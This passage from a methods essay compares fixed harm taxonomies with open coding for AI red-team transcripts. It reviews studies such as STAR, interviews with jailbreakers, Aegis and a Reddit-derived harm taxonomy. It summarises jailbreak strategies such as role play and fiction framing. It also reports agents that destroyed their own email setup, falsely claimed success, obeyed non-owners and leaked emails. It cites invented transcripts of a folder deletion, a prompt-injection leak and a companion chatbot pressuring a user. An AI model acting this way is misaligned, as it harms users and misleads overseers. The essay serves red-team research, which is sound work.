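In January 2024, 225 people used these instructions to produce 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model, averaging about 16 turns each. Afterwards, each tester recorded whether the model had broken the assigned rule or any other. Asking about other rules adds almost no work and captures some violations that testers find by accident, but only violations of rules already in the policy.

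To check coverage, Weidinger and colleagues compared their conversations with two earlier collections, one from Anthropic and one from a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. Testers in both had received more open-ended instructions. The comparison also included real conversations that users had flagged because the model did something undesirable. Software grouped up to 4,000 conversations from each source into 20 clusters by meaning, and people named the clusters.

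| Source | Three largest clusters | Their share of the source |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | Gender and race bias; racism; medical topics | 56% |
| Anthropic | Help with malicious acts; sexual or creative writing; crime | 52% |
| DEF CON | Refusals and AI training; personal and financial data; passwords | 43% |
| Flagged by users | Advice; images and software; refusals | 55% |

The shares are calculated from the published cluster counts. They support the claim that instructions control what testers attack, because STAR's testers were told to target race and gender and did. The evidence that STAR gives broader coverage is weaker. The paper describes STAR's clustering as low compared with the other methods in one place, but as similar in the caption to its cluster map. By the crude measure in the table, STAR is slightly more concentrated than either open-ended exercise. The more cautious claim that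 open-ended instructions didn't produce broader coverage is better supported.

Weidinger and colleagues say that the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. The exercises used different models, people and goals as well as different instructions. The clusters also group conversations mainly by subject, so two medical conversations would be in the same cluster even if the model gave a dangerous dose in one and leaked a patient's record in the other.

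In the cluster table, 426 of the 3,165 conversations that users had flagged were about images or software, compared with only 12 of the 11,626 red-team conversations from all three exercises, and none of those 12 came from STAR. The task explains some of the gap, since STAR's testers couldn't upload files. But the testers with open-ended instructions missed the subject almost as completely as those who followed a template, so removing the list of harms doesn't by itself lead testers to the problems that ordinary users run into.

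Steering works much better for answering questions the team already has. Because the program assigned groups at random, the researchers could compare failure rates across them. Neither race nor gender alone made a significant difference, but the combination did. The model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Testers choosing their own targets might never have produced enough conversations about each combination to show this. A fixed list is good for this kind of discovery, a new finding about a hazard that was on the list from the start.

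The study also varied the coders while keeping the rules the same. For attacks on a demographic group, annotators from that group judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for annotators from outside it. The gap for stereotypes was small and not significant. Annotators from the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. A team can therefore miss a harm, even one with a category and a clear definition, if its coders don't include the people who would recognise it.

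Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that such tight instructions may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise, and suggest giving them the parameters only as a starting point. Either way, a team should store the instructions with each transcript, so that a coder who finds no cases of emotional pressure can check whether the instructions gave anyone a chance to provoke one.

### A test on one set of transcripts

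None of these experiments compares people coding the same red-team transcripts with a list and without one. They also don't test whether a language model forces transcripts into the categories of a codebook it is given, which is a pressing question now that software does so much of the sorting.

The fault-tree design would adapt well to both. Suppose careful coders have already put 100 of 1,000 transcripts under "privacy". The team gives all 1,000 to new coders with a codebook that leaves out privacy, and records where they put those 100. If 20 end up under "Other", the coders put the remaining 80 in categories where they don't belong. With 100 cases, the margin of error on that 20 per cent is about 8 points either way, and wider if the coders differ much among themselves. A third group codes without any list, and the team checks whether they create a category like privacy. With a language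 model as the coder, the team could remove each of the twelve categories in turn in twelve more runs.

The share of items coded "Other" in such a test is probably an upper estimate of how often coders notice a missing category, because they already know about privacy. A coder who finds no category for privacy will suspect a mistake and say so, but she is less likely to notice that a category is missing for a hazard she has never heard of.

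## Studies that built their categories from the data

If starting without a list helps coders notice new hazards, studies that built their own categories should have found hazards missing from the published taxonomies. Researchers have built categories from interviews about attacks, logs of AI agents at work and complaints on Reddit. These studies give some idea of what open coding finds and how far to trust it, though most of their material isn't red-team transcripts.

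### Interviews with people who attack models

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, a few professionally and most in their own time. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The researchers started with the people most active in online discussions and asked each one for further names. As grounded theory requires, they used what they learned in the first interview to change the later ones. Concrete examples had made the conversation much more productive, so they began asking people to share their screens and attack a model while they talked.

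The open coding had four rounds:

- Two of the researchers coded three interviews together.
- They invited one of the interviewees to join them as a third coder, and the three divided ten more interviews between them.
- All three coded two interviews jointly, discussed their differences and wrote descriptions of many of the tags (their word for codes).
- The first author coded the remaining 13 alone.

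Twenty-three of the 28 interviews had only one coder. The researchers report no agreement statistic, which is normal for this method but gives readers little evidence of how consistent the coding was.

Open coding produced 265 tags on more than 2,000 passages. The researchers grouped the tags into 16 categories but left more than 40 uncategorised, including "privacy", "agent" and "persuasion", which are common subjects in AI safety. Open coding can therefore also produce a large "Other" category, at least at this early stage. Ren and colleagues openly coded their own interviews about red teaming and sorted the resulting 266 codes into 31 categories. The interviews covered different topics, so the comparison is loose, but the number of categories probably depends a good deal on when a team decides to stop grouping.

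To find the attack strategies, Inie and colleagues went back to 190 passages tagged "strategy" and 134 tagged "tool". They made notes on each passage, listed possible names, sorted the names into specific techniques and broader strategies, and reread the passages to check them. This gave 35 techniques under 12 strategies, though only 34 techniques are distinct because one appears under two strategies. The strategies fall into five groups: changing the language or format of a request, persuading the model as one might persuade a person, describing a world with different rules, moving the request into fiction, and using tricks that rely on knowing how models work. Most of the technique names come from the interviewees, but the researchers made up the strategy names.

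The resulting taxonomy covers attack strategies rather than harms, so it could help a red team record how its testers attacked a system, but it can't show whether AILuminate's list of hazards has a gap. The researchers say that many of the techniques no longer work on popular models, and that techniques go out of date sooner than strategies do. A codebook that groups techniques under strategies should therefore need fewer changes at the upper level.

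The interviewees brought up harms without being asked. The researchers sorted these by whether the user was trying to produce something harmful, and by whether the person exposed to it was the user or someone else. "Suggesting self-harm" appears both as something users seek and as something that happens to them. A coder using AILuminate's list would put both under suicide and self-harm. The difference can matter because a tester who spends twenty messages provoking a model into insulting him probably won't be shocked by the insult.

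As far as the researchers know, earlier taxonomies of language-model harms made neither distinction. The first, which concerns intent, isn't entirely new, since Weidinger and colleagues' 2021 list already had a separate area for malicious uses. But that list makes intent part of the category, while the interview study treats it as a separate question that a coder could answer for every transcript, whatever the harm.

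Some of the findings reflect the choice of interviewees as much as what they said. The researchers define red teaming as non-malicious and manual, among other things. But they had recruited people who shared their attacks openly, so a criminal who kept his methods secret would not have been in the sample, and they were interested in attacks that people write by hand. The researchers also chose the name "red teaming". Only four interviewees used it, while six called the activity "prompt engineering", and interviewees gave more than twenty other names, including "alchemy".

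Another team might have drawn different categories from the same interviews. Inie and colleagues respond to this concern by noting that most categories in other researchers' taxonomies of attacks overlap with theirs. Liu and colleagues, for instance, sorted 78 prompts from one website into ten comparable patterns, and Yu and colleagues found eight approaches, including role play, in a study with 92 participants. This overlap is encouraging because those teams used different data. But Inie and colleagues matched the categories informally, and the attackers copied freely from one another. One interviewee estimated that the active community was at most a dozen people on Twitter. Several teams may have found the same categories partly because they were studying the same few people's ideas.

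### Logs of agents at work

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of a red-team exercise in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six AI agents. The agents had email accounts, access to a chat server and unrestricted use of their own virtual machines. The paper presents eleven case studies of what went wrong.

In the first, a researcher who wasn't the agent's owner emailed it a made-up password as a secret and later asked it to delete the email. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its own email setup instead. It then reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the provider's website. Shapira and colleagues found false reports of success in several of their cases, and the invented transcript about the deleted folder follows much the same pattern.

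The paper is weaker evidence for open coding than it first appears. Its account of the evaluation describes how people tested the agents, but not who read the logs, whether anyone labelled all of them, or how the team settled on eleven cases. The case titles also wouldn't work as codes, because they overlap. One names a cause (obeying people who don't own the agent) and the next names an outcome (disclosing sensitive information). In the first case, an agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, so a coder could reasonably file that incident under either title.

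None of this is a fault in a study that set out to show that certain failures exist, since one clear example is enough for that. The team deliberately left out weaknesses that other researchers had already documented, such as models making up facts, unless they affected the security of real users. The cases are therefore skewed towards new hazards and can't show how common these are relative to familiar ones. The full chat logs are public, though, so other researchers could code them both with an existing list of harms and without one.

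A more widely used taxonomy of system records comes from Cemri and colleagues (2025), who studied systems in which several AI agents work together. Nobody was trying to make these systems fail, so the records are not red-team data. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the taxonomy covers 1,642 traces, or records of what the agents did, from seven software frameworks. It has 14 failure modes in three groups: flaws in system design, breakdowns between the agents, and poor checking of the result.

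A language model labelled the traces. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) cites 94 per cent accuracy and a kappa of 0.77 between the model's labels and those of experts. If accuracy means plain agreement, chance agreement must have been about 74 per cent, probably because most failure modes are absent from most traces. These figures measure how well a language model can apply the finished list, but not whether a second team reading the same traces would have found the same 14 modes.

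For red teams, the choice of traces matters more than the kappa. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026) describes the failure modes as patterns found in runs that didn't complete their tasks. In the invented calendar transcript, the agent completes its task but leaks private data along the way. A taxonomy built from unfinished tasks may not include a category for that kind of failure.

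After Cemri and colleagues published their list, other researchers began to use it deductively. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) matches three failures to it. Two fit clearly. The third, in which agents seeking consensus settled on a midpoint, doesn't fit any single mode well, so the paper gives the closest one and says the match isn't clean. Without that remark, the third match would have been absorption. This can happen even with a list built from data, because its categories are no longer open once other researchers borrow them.

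*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) has a separate list of failure modes for agents that act for different people and keep information from one another. It maps this list onto Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy and describes the mapping as approximate. The new list has five modes for how agents find and delegate work. Two of these have no counterpart in the older taxonomy, and two more are sharper forms of an existing mode. Three of the older modes, which assume that the agents share a single process, have no counterpart in the new list. A red team that built its codebook from chatbot transcripts should expect similar gaps when it starts to test agents.

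### From Reddit posts to a list of harms

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, had far more data than anyone could code by hand. They collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from 1,000 forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model did most of the reading, at a cost of about $3,500:

1. It picked out the posts about harm from AI, of which there were about 575,000.
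2. It coded six features of each post: who was affected, who was using the AI, why the author was posting, how serious the author thought the problem was, and what kinds of data and AI capability were involved. It then wrote a short summary of the post, using both the text and these codes.
3. It listed the main concepts in each summary, such as "API token leaks". This gave 1.6 million concepts.
4. It merged similar concepts, 200 at a time, until 43,000 were left.
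5. It took the 20,000 that covered the most posts and arranged them, in a single prompt, into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.
6. It went back to the full posts and assigned each to one or more of these.

The second step is deductive. The researchers revised the six features three times on a sample of 200 posts and fixed them before the model coded the full dataset. The features describe the circumstances of a post, not the kind of harm. A red team could do the same by fixing its codes for attack strategy and for what the system did, and using open coding only for the harms.

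Rowe and colleagues say they built the taxonomy entirely from the bottom up, without seeding it from existing ones. That may be true of the last few steps, but the summaries drew on the codes, and the codebook drew partly on earlier categorisations of AI harms. The language model's training data also very probably included published harm taxonomies. Kelle's point that nobody codes with a blank mind seems to apply to software too. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that they can't examine a model's assumptions the way qualitative researchers examine their own.

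The first step is less accurate than its headline figures. The researchers checked 100 posts, 50 that the filter had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. The reported precision of 0.70 means that 15 of the 50 accepted posts weren't about AI harm. At that rate, roughly 170,000 of the 575,000 posts in the dataset don't belong there. The reported recall, the share of real harm posts that the filter caught, is 0.97, because only one of the 50 rejected posts was about harm. But the filter rejected nine times as many posts as it accepted. If one in 50 of all the rejected posts were about harm, the filter would have missed about 100,000 harm posts, and recall would be around 0.80. A single post is a very rough basis for that estimate, but the true recall could easily be well below 0.97.

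Missed posts are the more serious error when looking for new categories, because a filter will probably miss harms unlike those its designers had in mind. The fifth step has a similar weakness. It left more than half of the merged concepts out of the final prompt because too few posts mentioned them. This is reasonable for a study of what bothers Reddit users, but a red team that did the same would lose rare hazards.

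### What matched the expert list

Rowe and colleagues compared their Reddit taxonomy with the 24 subdomains in *The AI risk repository*. Two researchers independently judged whether the Reddit taxonomy covered each subdomain. They agreed on 21, with a kappa of 0.79, and settled the other three by discussion.

| Area of the expert taxonomy | Covered | Partly covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
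| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Misinformation | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Human-computer interaction | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 8 | 3 |

The Reddit taxonomy fully covers only 13 of the 24 risks, so the paper's claim that it "reliably covers established expert-defined risks" is generous. The claim is fair for harms that people meet in daily life, such as bias, scams and leaks. Coverage is worst for the safety of AI systems themselves. The taxonomy only partly covers dangerous capabilities and AI that pursues its own goals, which many red teams would care about most.

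The three subdomains with no match are the concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. Weapons development is also missing, so one of the misuse subdomains counts as only partly covered. Rowe and colleagues found some posts on the missing topics, but too few to justify a category. They add that people find it hard to connect society-wide harms with a particular AI product. Over 70 per cent of the posts were about harm to the person writing.

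### What was finer, and what was new

Privacy is the best example of the Reddit taxonomy's finer detail. The expert taxonomy has one subdomain for it, while the Reddit taxonomy has four subcategories: leaks of personal information, leaks of business secrets, surveillance, and the use of people's data for training without their consent. The division is useful because these problems call for different remedies. For instance, a company can stop one user's data from appearing in another's session without addressing consent for training.

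The paper's claim that top-down taxonomies often treat privacy as a single category is overstated. Weidinger and colleagues had already split privacy into several risks in their 2021 list, and of the four Reddit subcategories, only the one on training consent has no close match there. Although the Reddit categories were missing from the list chosen for comparison, most were already known in the field.

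Rowe and colleagues also name four harms that they say the expert taxonomy lacks:

- unfair treatment of gig workers by the software that manages them
- use of customers' data for training without their consent
- extra work for employees whose managers adopt AI too early
- grief when a company discontinues an AI companion

In their own mapping, however, they match the subcategories that contain the first three harms to subdomains of the expert taxonomy. The gig-work subcategory, for example, helps cover both unequal performance across groups and declining job quality. These three look more like narrower versions of listed harms than missing ones, and only the grief has no counterpart in the mapping.

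The grief subcategory contains about 8,500 posts, or 1.5 per cent of the dataset. Posts jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and temporarily withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. Some people wrote about the model as if it were a friend who had died. Grief deserves its own category under the test of cause, victim and remedy. The cause is a company's decision about its product, and the remedies proposed in the paper, such as advance notice and a way to keep old chats, have little to do with how a model answers a prompt.

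Rowe and colleagues say that none of the expert taxonomies they reviewed has a category directly equivalent to the distress that companion apps can cause when the service changes, though they compared only one taxonomy systematically. They cite De Freitas and Cohen, who had already described this distress, so it had probably just not been added to the taxonomies yet. Red teaming is also poorly suited to finding this harm, which appears only after months of conversation and then a change that the tester doesn't control.

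The six invented transcripts are another way to compare the lists. The right-hand column below shows a new coding of those transcripts with the Reddit subcategories, not a result from the study.

| Transcript | AILuminate | Taxonomy of Rowe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Insult | Hate | No close match |
| 2. Painkiller | Specialised advice | Factual hallucinations |
| 3. Companion | Other | Addiction and dependency (rough match) |
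| 4. Deleted folder | Other | Runaway agent actions |
| 5. Kettle review | Nonviolent crimes, with an added rule | No close match |
| 6. Calendar | Privacy, with added rules | Prompt injection; leaks of personal information |

The two agent transcripts fit the Reddit taxonomy much better. Its definition of runaway agent actions includes unauthorised changes to files, and one post in that subcategory describes an agent that deleted a user's entire home directory. But the taxonomy has no suitable subcategory for a chatbot that insults immigrants. The nearest one covers discrimination by systems such as facial recognition. People who post about AI tend to complain about what it did to them, and may be less likely to report that it wrote something vile when they asked it to.

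A coder could easily absorb the companion transcript into an existing subcategory here. The dependency subcategory covers users who can't stop using the chatbot, whatever it says to them. Filing the chatbot's plea for the user to stay there would record a problem with the user's habits but not the pressure the chatbot applied. The grief subcategory doesn't fit either, because it covers people whose companion was taken away.

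### How far to trust the counts

A Reddit post is one person's account of what happened. One user wrote that a coding tool had started to discuss someone else's project and had shown him passwords and internal web addresses. This may have been a serious leak, or the model may have made up convincing details. Readers can't tell which from the post, but a red-team analyst with the full log could look for evidence. Reddit users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated.

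Some of the posts don't describe anything a system did, because the researchers included fears about AI if the writer was clearly distressed. Anxiety about AI, including fear of losing a career to it, appears in about 41,000 of the 82,000 posts on psychological harm. Rowe and colleagues call the posts noisy traces of harm. Posts like these can still suggest a category, because a category needs only a few believable examples, but they are much less useful for deciding which harm is most common.

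Assigning posts to categories adds more uncertainty. Two researchers judged whether all, some or none of the model's labels for each of 60 posts were correct. They agreed on 71.7 per cent of the posts, with a kappa of 0.31. The researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, a related statistic that drops less when most answers are the same. It was 0.65. After resolving their disagreements, they counted 89.2 per cent of the labels as correct. They judged only labels the model had given, so the check doesn't measure how often the model left one out.

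Nobody knows how many of the 47 subcategories would reappear if another team analysed the same posts. One model created the hierarchy in one final prompt, and Rowe and colleagues say they can't tell how human researchers would have divided the material. They suggest comparing taxonomies from different models and prompts. This would be cheap, since building the taxonomy and assigning the posts to it cost $127 for the full dataset. Such a comparison would miss any blind spots the models share, so a few people should also code a sample by hand.

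Many posts didn't fit the categories, even though the categories were built from the data. The model put 21,629 posts in "Other". It gave about 24,000 more labels that named only a main category because no subcategory was right, and a third of those were under psychological harm. About one in ten posts in that category (8,095) describe some kind of distress that the four subcategories don't cover. A team looking for another harm like grief for a lost companion could start by reading those posts.

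## Hybrid designs: fixed categories with a way to add new ones

A team can keep a fixed list of categories and still find new hazards, as long as somebody reads the cases that don't fit and has the authority to change the list. In some hybrid designs, only the researchers can propose a category, and only before coding starts, while in others any coder can propose one halfway through a transcript.

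### Anthropic's 20 tags

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the exercise that produced Anthropic's public red-team corpus. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to say something harmful. The instructions gave a few example topics, but workers could choose their own.

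The researchers randomly sampled 1,000 attacks, 500 on each of two versions of their largest model. Three reviewers read each transcript, rated the attack's success, and assigned it up to two of 20 topic tags. The researchers based the tags on published harm taxonomies, industry guidelines for content moderation, and their own reading of the 100 most harmful conversations in the corpus.

Reading those 100 conversations gave the data some influence on the list, but they were only the most severe 0.25 per cent or so of the corpus. A companion chatbot's plea would probably never rank among the 100 worst replies. A random sample of 100 would have been more likely to include mild but unfamiliar problems, though it would have included fewer severe ones.

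The five most common tags were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour (such as lying and cheating), and bullying and harassment. Rarer tags included child abuse, self-harm, terrorism and organised crime, and animal abuse. Among the top five, attacks seeking non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler.

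This ranking partly reflects who did the testing. About 50 workers produced about 80 per cent of the attacks. Some of them saved time by reusing a template that requested an insulting term beginning with a given letter, changing the letter and the targeted group. The instructions also advised workers to avoid topics they would find too upsetting, so the rarity of child abuse in the sample is weak evidence of how readily the models would have discussed it.

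Ganguli and colleagues report that "Other" was among the prevalent tags and conclude that a fixed set of tags is "unlikely to be comprehensive". They suggest combining a taxonomy with bottom-up analysis, since testers may discover attack types that the taxonomy doesn't cover.

That is sensible advice, but a large "Other" category is weak evidence of new hazards, since it can hold many other things too. The researchers don't break it down or describe later creating new tags from it. The transcripts and tags are public, so someone could still do this, and reading at most 1,000 transcripts would take days rather than months.

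The published agreement figures cover only whether an attack succeeded, so they don't help to judge the tags. Fleiss's kappa, which can measure agreement among more than two raters, was 0.32 for the three reviewers and the original attacker on a five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no, and to 0.55 when the attacker was also left out. Reviewers who disagreed this much about whether an attack worked may also have disagreed about its topic.

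Ganguli and colleagues knew of several things that the corpus lacked:

- The models had learned from Python code, but they saw no attacks that asked for harmful programs. They could have mentioned code in the instructions, but chose to be less prescriptive so as to encourage creativity.
- Anthropic's staff found in informal tests that a model would produce offensive material if they asked it to play a malevolent character. The public dataset has no such attacks.
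- Experts who red-teamed the image generator DALL·E 2 had a category for copyright and trademarks, which the Anthropic study neither found nor considered.

Role play is an attack strategy, so it doesn't belong on a list of harms. The other two gaps are in the data, and no coding method would have filled them.

The study also included a more open analysis of the whole corpus. The researchers used one of their models to turn each transcript into numbers, plotted similar transcripts close together, and labelled the clusters by hand. They found a small cluster about animal abuse, another of subtle attempts to elicit misinformation, and 916 attempts to get personal information. Making a map like this takes little work and lets researchers look beyond the 2.6 per cent of attacks that people tagged. However, like the clusters in the STAR study, it tends to group transcripts by subject rather than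 by type of failure.

### Aegis and the annotators' own categories

NVIDIA's Aegis project let its annotators name harms that its fixed categories didn't cover. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author as the AILuminate paper, Shaona Ghosh, describes a dataset for training software that filters harmful chats. The prompts came from four public sources, including Anthropic's data on harmlessness, and an open model, Mistral 7B, wrote new replies. The dataset is related to red-team data but isn't a set of red-team transcripts. Of the 29,048 items that people labelled, 16,880 were prompts with no reply.

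The annotators had twelve core categories: hate, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, violence, threats, harassment, profanity, suicide and self-harm, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, criminal planning and confessions, and privacy. They could apply more than one, but had to use as few as the text required. If a harmful text fit none of these, they chose "Other" and then picked from a set of further categories or wrote their own, with an explanation. The researchers later sorted these answers into nine finer categories.

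Annotators used a separate label, "Needs Caution", for texts that might or might not be harmful. This is close to the split recommended earlier between "can't tell what happened" and "clear problem, no category". The separate label makes "Other" easier to interpret, since an annotator who chose "Other" had already decided that something was wrong.

By majority vote, 15,012 of the items were unsafe, 10,196 were safe and 3,840 needed caution. Ghosh and colleagues report at least three annotations per item, 86,736 in total, and agreement of about 74 per cent. The total is inconsistent with the minimum per item, because three annotations for each of the 29,048 items would come to 87,144. The same total and agreement figure appear in *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the first version of the dataset, where they describe 26,541 items. The later paper probably repeats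 them without an update.

The 74 per cent is also raw agreement. If it refers to the choice between safe, unsafe and needs caution, and the majority shares above roughly match how often annotators chose each label, chance agreement would be about 41 per cent and kappa about 0.56. Agreement on the type of hazard could be quite different.

In the first version of the dataset, annotators labelled only 132 items "Other", about 1 per cent of the 12,587 with any harm category. Either the twelve categories covered almost everything, or annotators put items into categories that didn't really fit. The fault-tree experiments suggest that people do this with the categories they are given, and the instructions to these annotators mention "Other" only for texts that fit no established category.

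Quality checks would not have shown whether the existing categories contained new hazards. Project leads audited at least a tenth of the items, but they checked the labels against the project's guidelines. An auditor who follows the guidelines will approve a new hazard labelled "criminal planning" if the wording is broad enough to cover it. That category was the largest, with 2,979 items, so it would be a good place to start rereading.

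"Needs Caution" may hide more than "Other" does. In the first version, it held 3,461 items, 26 times as many as "Other". An annotator who reads a companion chatbot's plea may well feel that something is off without being sure it is harmful, and would naturally choose "Needs Caution". When the researchers trained the 2025 classifiers, they counted every "Needs Caution" item as safe. That is reasonable for a filter that shouldn't block too much, but a red team that did the same would lose its most puzzling transcripts.

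### Whether the nine categories were new

Ghosh and colleagues present the free-text option as a way to discover new hazards. It produced nine categories that were missing from their core list, but judging by the names, all nine had close counterparts elsewhere.

| Finer category in Aegis 2.0 | An earlier counterpart |
|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | Fraud and scams, in Weidinger and colleagues' 2021 list |
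| Malware | Code for cyber attacks, in the same list |
| Politics, misinformation and conspiracy | Misinformation and disinformation, in the same list |
| Manipulation | Targeted manipulation and exploiting users' trust, in the same list |
| Illegal activity | Leading users to illegal acts, in the same list |
| Immoral or unethical content | Non-violent unethical behaviour, in Anthropic's 2022 tags |
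| Copyright, trademark and plagiarism | Copyright and trademarks, in the DALL·E 2 red team's categories |
| Unauthorised advice | Specialised advice, in the MLCommons list |
| High-risk government decision-making | A heading in OpenAI's usage policy of March 2023 |

All nine therefore seem to be already known in the field, though they were new to the codebook. The exercise still has some use, since a team whose list lacks fraud needs to find that out. But comparing the core list with a few published taxonomies would have revealed most of the gaps in an afternoon.

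Such ordinary categories were missing because the team began its core list with the categories that existing taxonomies had in common, which left out any that appeared on only one list. The "Other" category then recovered some of these.

It is also unclear how many of the nine came from the annotators' own words. The 2024 paper already lists eight of them under "Other", some with slightly different names, and has "economic harm" where the 2025 paper has "manipulation". The instructions also gave annotators examples of "Other" categories, which may have come from earlier free-text answers. But few annotators would come up with the phrase "high-risk government decision-making" on their own, and OpenAI's policy also had a heading for economic harm.

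Suggestions make the answers much easier to merge, because people won't each invent their own name for fraud. They also turn an open question back into a closed one, with the effects that Schuman and Presser found when they handed people a card. A team that wants both open answers and easy merging could ask for the free-text description first and show the suggestions afterwards.

When someone sorts the free text, an unusual answer could again be absorbed into a category such as "illegal activity" or "immoral or unethical content", which are broad enough to take almost anything. Storing the annotator's original words next to the standardised label prevents the answer from being lost and takes almost no extra work.

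The finer categories would help with two of the six invented transcripts. The kettle review fits "fraud and deception" without an added rule, and the companion chatbot's plea fits "manipulation" fairly well. The deleted folder still has no category, as expected, since the Aegis data contains conversations and no agents' actions.

### Effects on a safety classifier

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether the finer categories improve a classifier. They trained the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same items with the same safe and unsafe labels, and varied whether its instructions listed the nine categories. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. A perfect score is 1.

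| Test set | Core categories only | With the nine finer categories |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation data, prompts | 0.789 | 0.759 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 0.816 | 0.833 |
| WildGuard, replies | 0.753 | 0.771 |
| XSTest, replies | 0.789 | 0.847 |
| Average | 0.787 | 0.803 |
| Average, with refusals added to the training data | 0.813 | 0.808 |

The researchers take the rise in the average as evidence that letting annotators write free text was worthwhile. Nearly all of the rise comes from one test set, XSTest, and the score on the OpenAI data fell. Once the training data included examples of a model refusing harmful requests, the shorter list did slightly better on average. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that refusal data can make up some of the difference.

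The test also involves judging only whether a text is harmful. A filter can block a fraud request without identifying it as fraud, so even a large gain would not have shown that the categories help anyone notice a new hazard.

The classifier named the hazard correctly up to 94 per cent of the time, but under a lenient scoring rule. The researchers grouped related categories and counted a label as correct if it fell in the right group. For an item that OpenAI's data marks as violence, for example, "criminal planning" and "guns and illegal weapons" both count as correct. A red team couldn't use this rule to look for absorption, because it would count some misfiled transcripts as correct.

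Another of their experiments is more useful for hybrid coding because it tested categories the team added after training. They wrote definitions for financial, legal and medical advice and for explicit image requests, then generated prompts to test each one. F1 was 0.72 for financial advice, 0.88 for legal, 0.90 for medical and 0.70 for image requests. When training included dialogues in which a chatbot had to keep to a set topic, F1 rose in all four categories, to between 0.75 and 0.94.

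If this holds more widely, a team could add "emotional pressure" to its codebook and have software apply it the same day. But these were fairly easy cases. "Unauthorised advice" was already one of the nine, so the training data probably contained similar prompts, and the researchers generated the test prompts to match the new definitions. Somebody also had to think of each category before the software could use it.

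### Making the leftovers a stage of their own

Aegis depended on annotators to report misfits one at a time. Best-fit framework synthesis, which Christopher Carroll and colleagues developed for reviews of health research, makes analysing the misfits a required stage:

1. Choose an existing framework that suits the material reasonably well.
2. Code the material against it.
3. Analyse whatever doesn't fit, without a list, and build new categories from it.
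4. Revise the framework to include them, and check it against the material.

*The AI risk repository*, a review based at MIT, used this method to organise 777 risks from 43 published documents. The team started from a later version of Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy, which had six areas, and added a seventh for the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, including AI that pursues its own goals. A large part of what AI safety researchers worry about falls in this area, so the gap was far more important than any that Aegis found. The team has since added a subdomain for risks that arise when several AI systems interact.

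The repository's team coded risks that other people had already identified and described, which makes it easier to see when a risk doesn't fit the existing categories. A coder reading a transcript of an agent deleting a folder has to recognise that something went wrong before asking whether the list covers it.

Every risk in the repository came from a published document, so any category it added could be new only to its starting framework. Red-team transcripts might contain hazards that nobody has published. The method would work on these transcripts, but step 3 covers only what step 2 left over, so it would miss any transcript that a coder had forced into an existing category.

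| Design | Who can propose a category | When | Who reads the leftovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tags | The researchers | Before tagging | Nobody, as far as the published account goes |
| Aegis | Annotators, though the researchers decide the final names | During annotation | The researchers, when they sort the free text |
| Best-fit framework synthesis | The review team | After the first round of coding | The review team, as a required stage |

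Other qualitative researchers add codes as they work, instead of waiting for leftovers to accumulate. Fereday and Muir-Cochrane (2006), in *Demonstrating Rigor Using Thematic Analysis*, studied how nurses receive feedback on their work. They wrote a set of codes in advance, based on their research questions and theory, and tested it on a small part of the data. While coding the rest, they added a code whenever a passage suggested something new. A red team that works this way can add a code for a new hazard on the day the hazard appears, as long as the team also recodes its earlier transcripts.

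Timmermans and Tavory (2012), in *Theory Construction in Qualitative Research*, recommend abductive analysis, which means reasoning from a surprising observation to an explanation that would make it unsurprising. They argue that researchers should know as many theories as possible before they start, because people are only surprised if they expected something else. This is nearly the opposite of Glaser's advice to avoid the literature, and it seems better suited to red teams. A coder who knows five harm taxonomies is more likely to notice that a transcript fits none of them than one who has seen only the team's list.

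Abductive analysis also suggests recording surprise separately from the category. This would help with cases like the early AIDS diagnoses, where the label was correct but unexpected for that patient. A coding form can have a box for "something about this was unexpected" next to every label, including labels that fit perfectly.

### A design that starts without the list

In the designs described so far, coders have a list of categories before they read most of the data. A team can instead begin with some blind open coding, done by coders who haven't seen the codebook. This has to come first because coders can't forget the codebook once they've seen it. They may know the field well, as Timmermans and Tavory would want, but they shouldn't know which categories the team intends to use.

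Suppose a team has 10,000 transcripts and the twelve AILuminate categories. It could proceed as follows:

1. Three people openly code the same 300 transcripts. The sample is random and comes from the whole corpus, including chats that software marked as harmless.
2. Two other people map the resulting codes to the taxonomy and mark each as a match, a partial match or no match. They look up the unmatched codes in other published taxonomies, which may already have a good definition, and add provisional categories where needed.
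3. Coders apply the revised list to all 10,000 transcripts. They can give several labels, choose between "can't tell what happened" and "clear problem, no category", and write a comment on any transcript.
4. One person reads everything in the two residual categories. Another rereads 90 random transcripts from each of the twelve original categories and writes down what happened in each, without first asking whether the label is acceptable.
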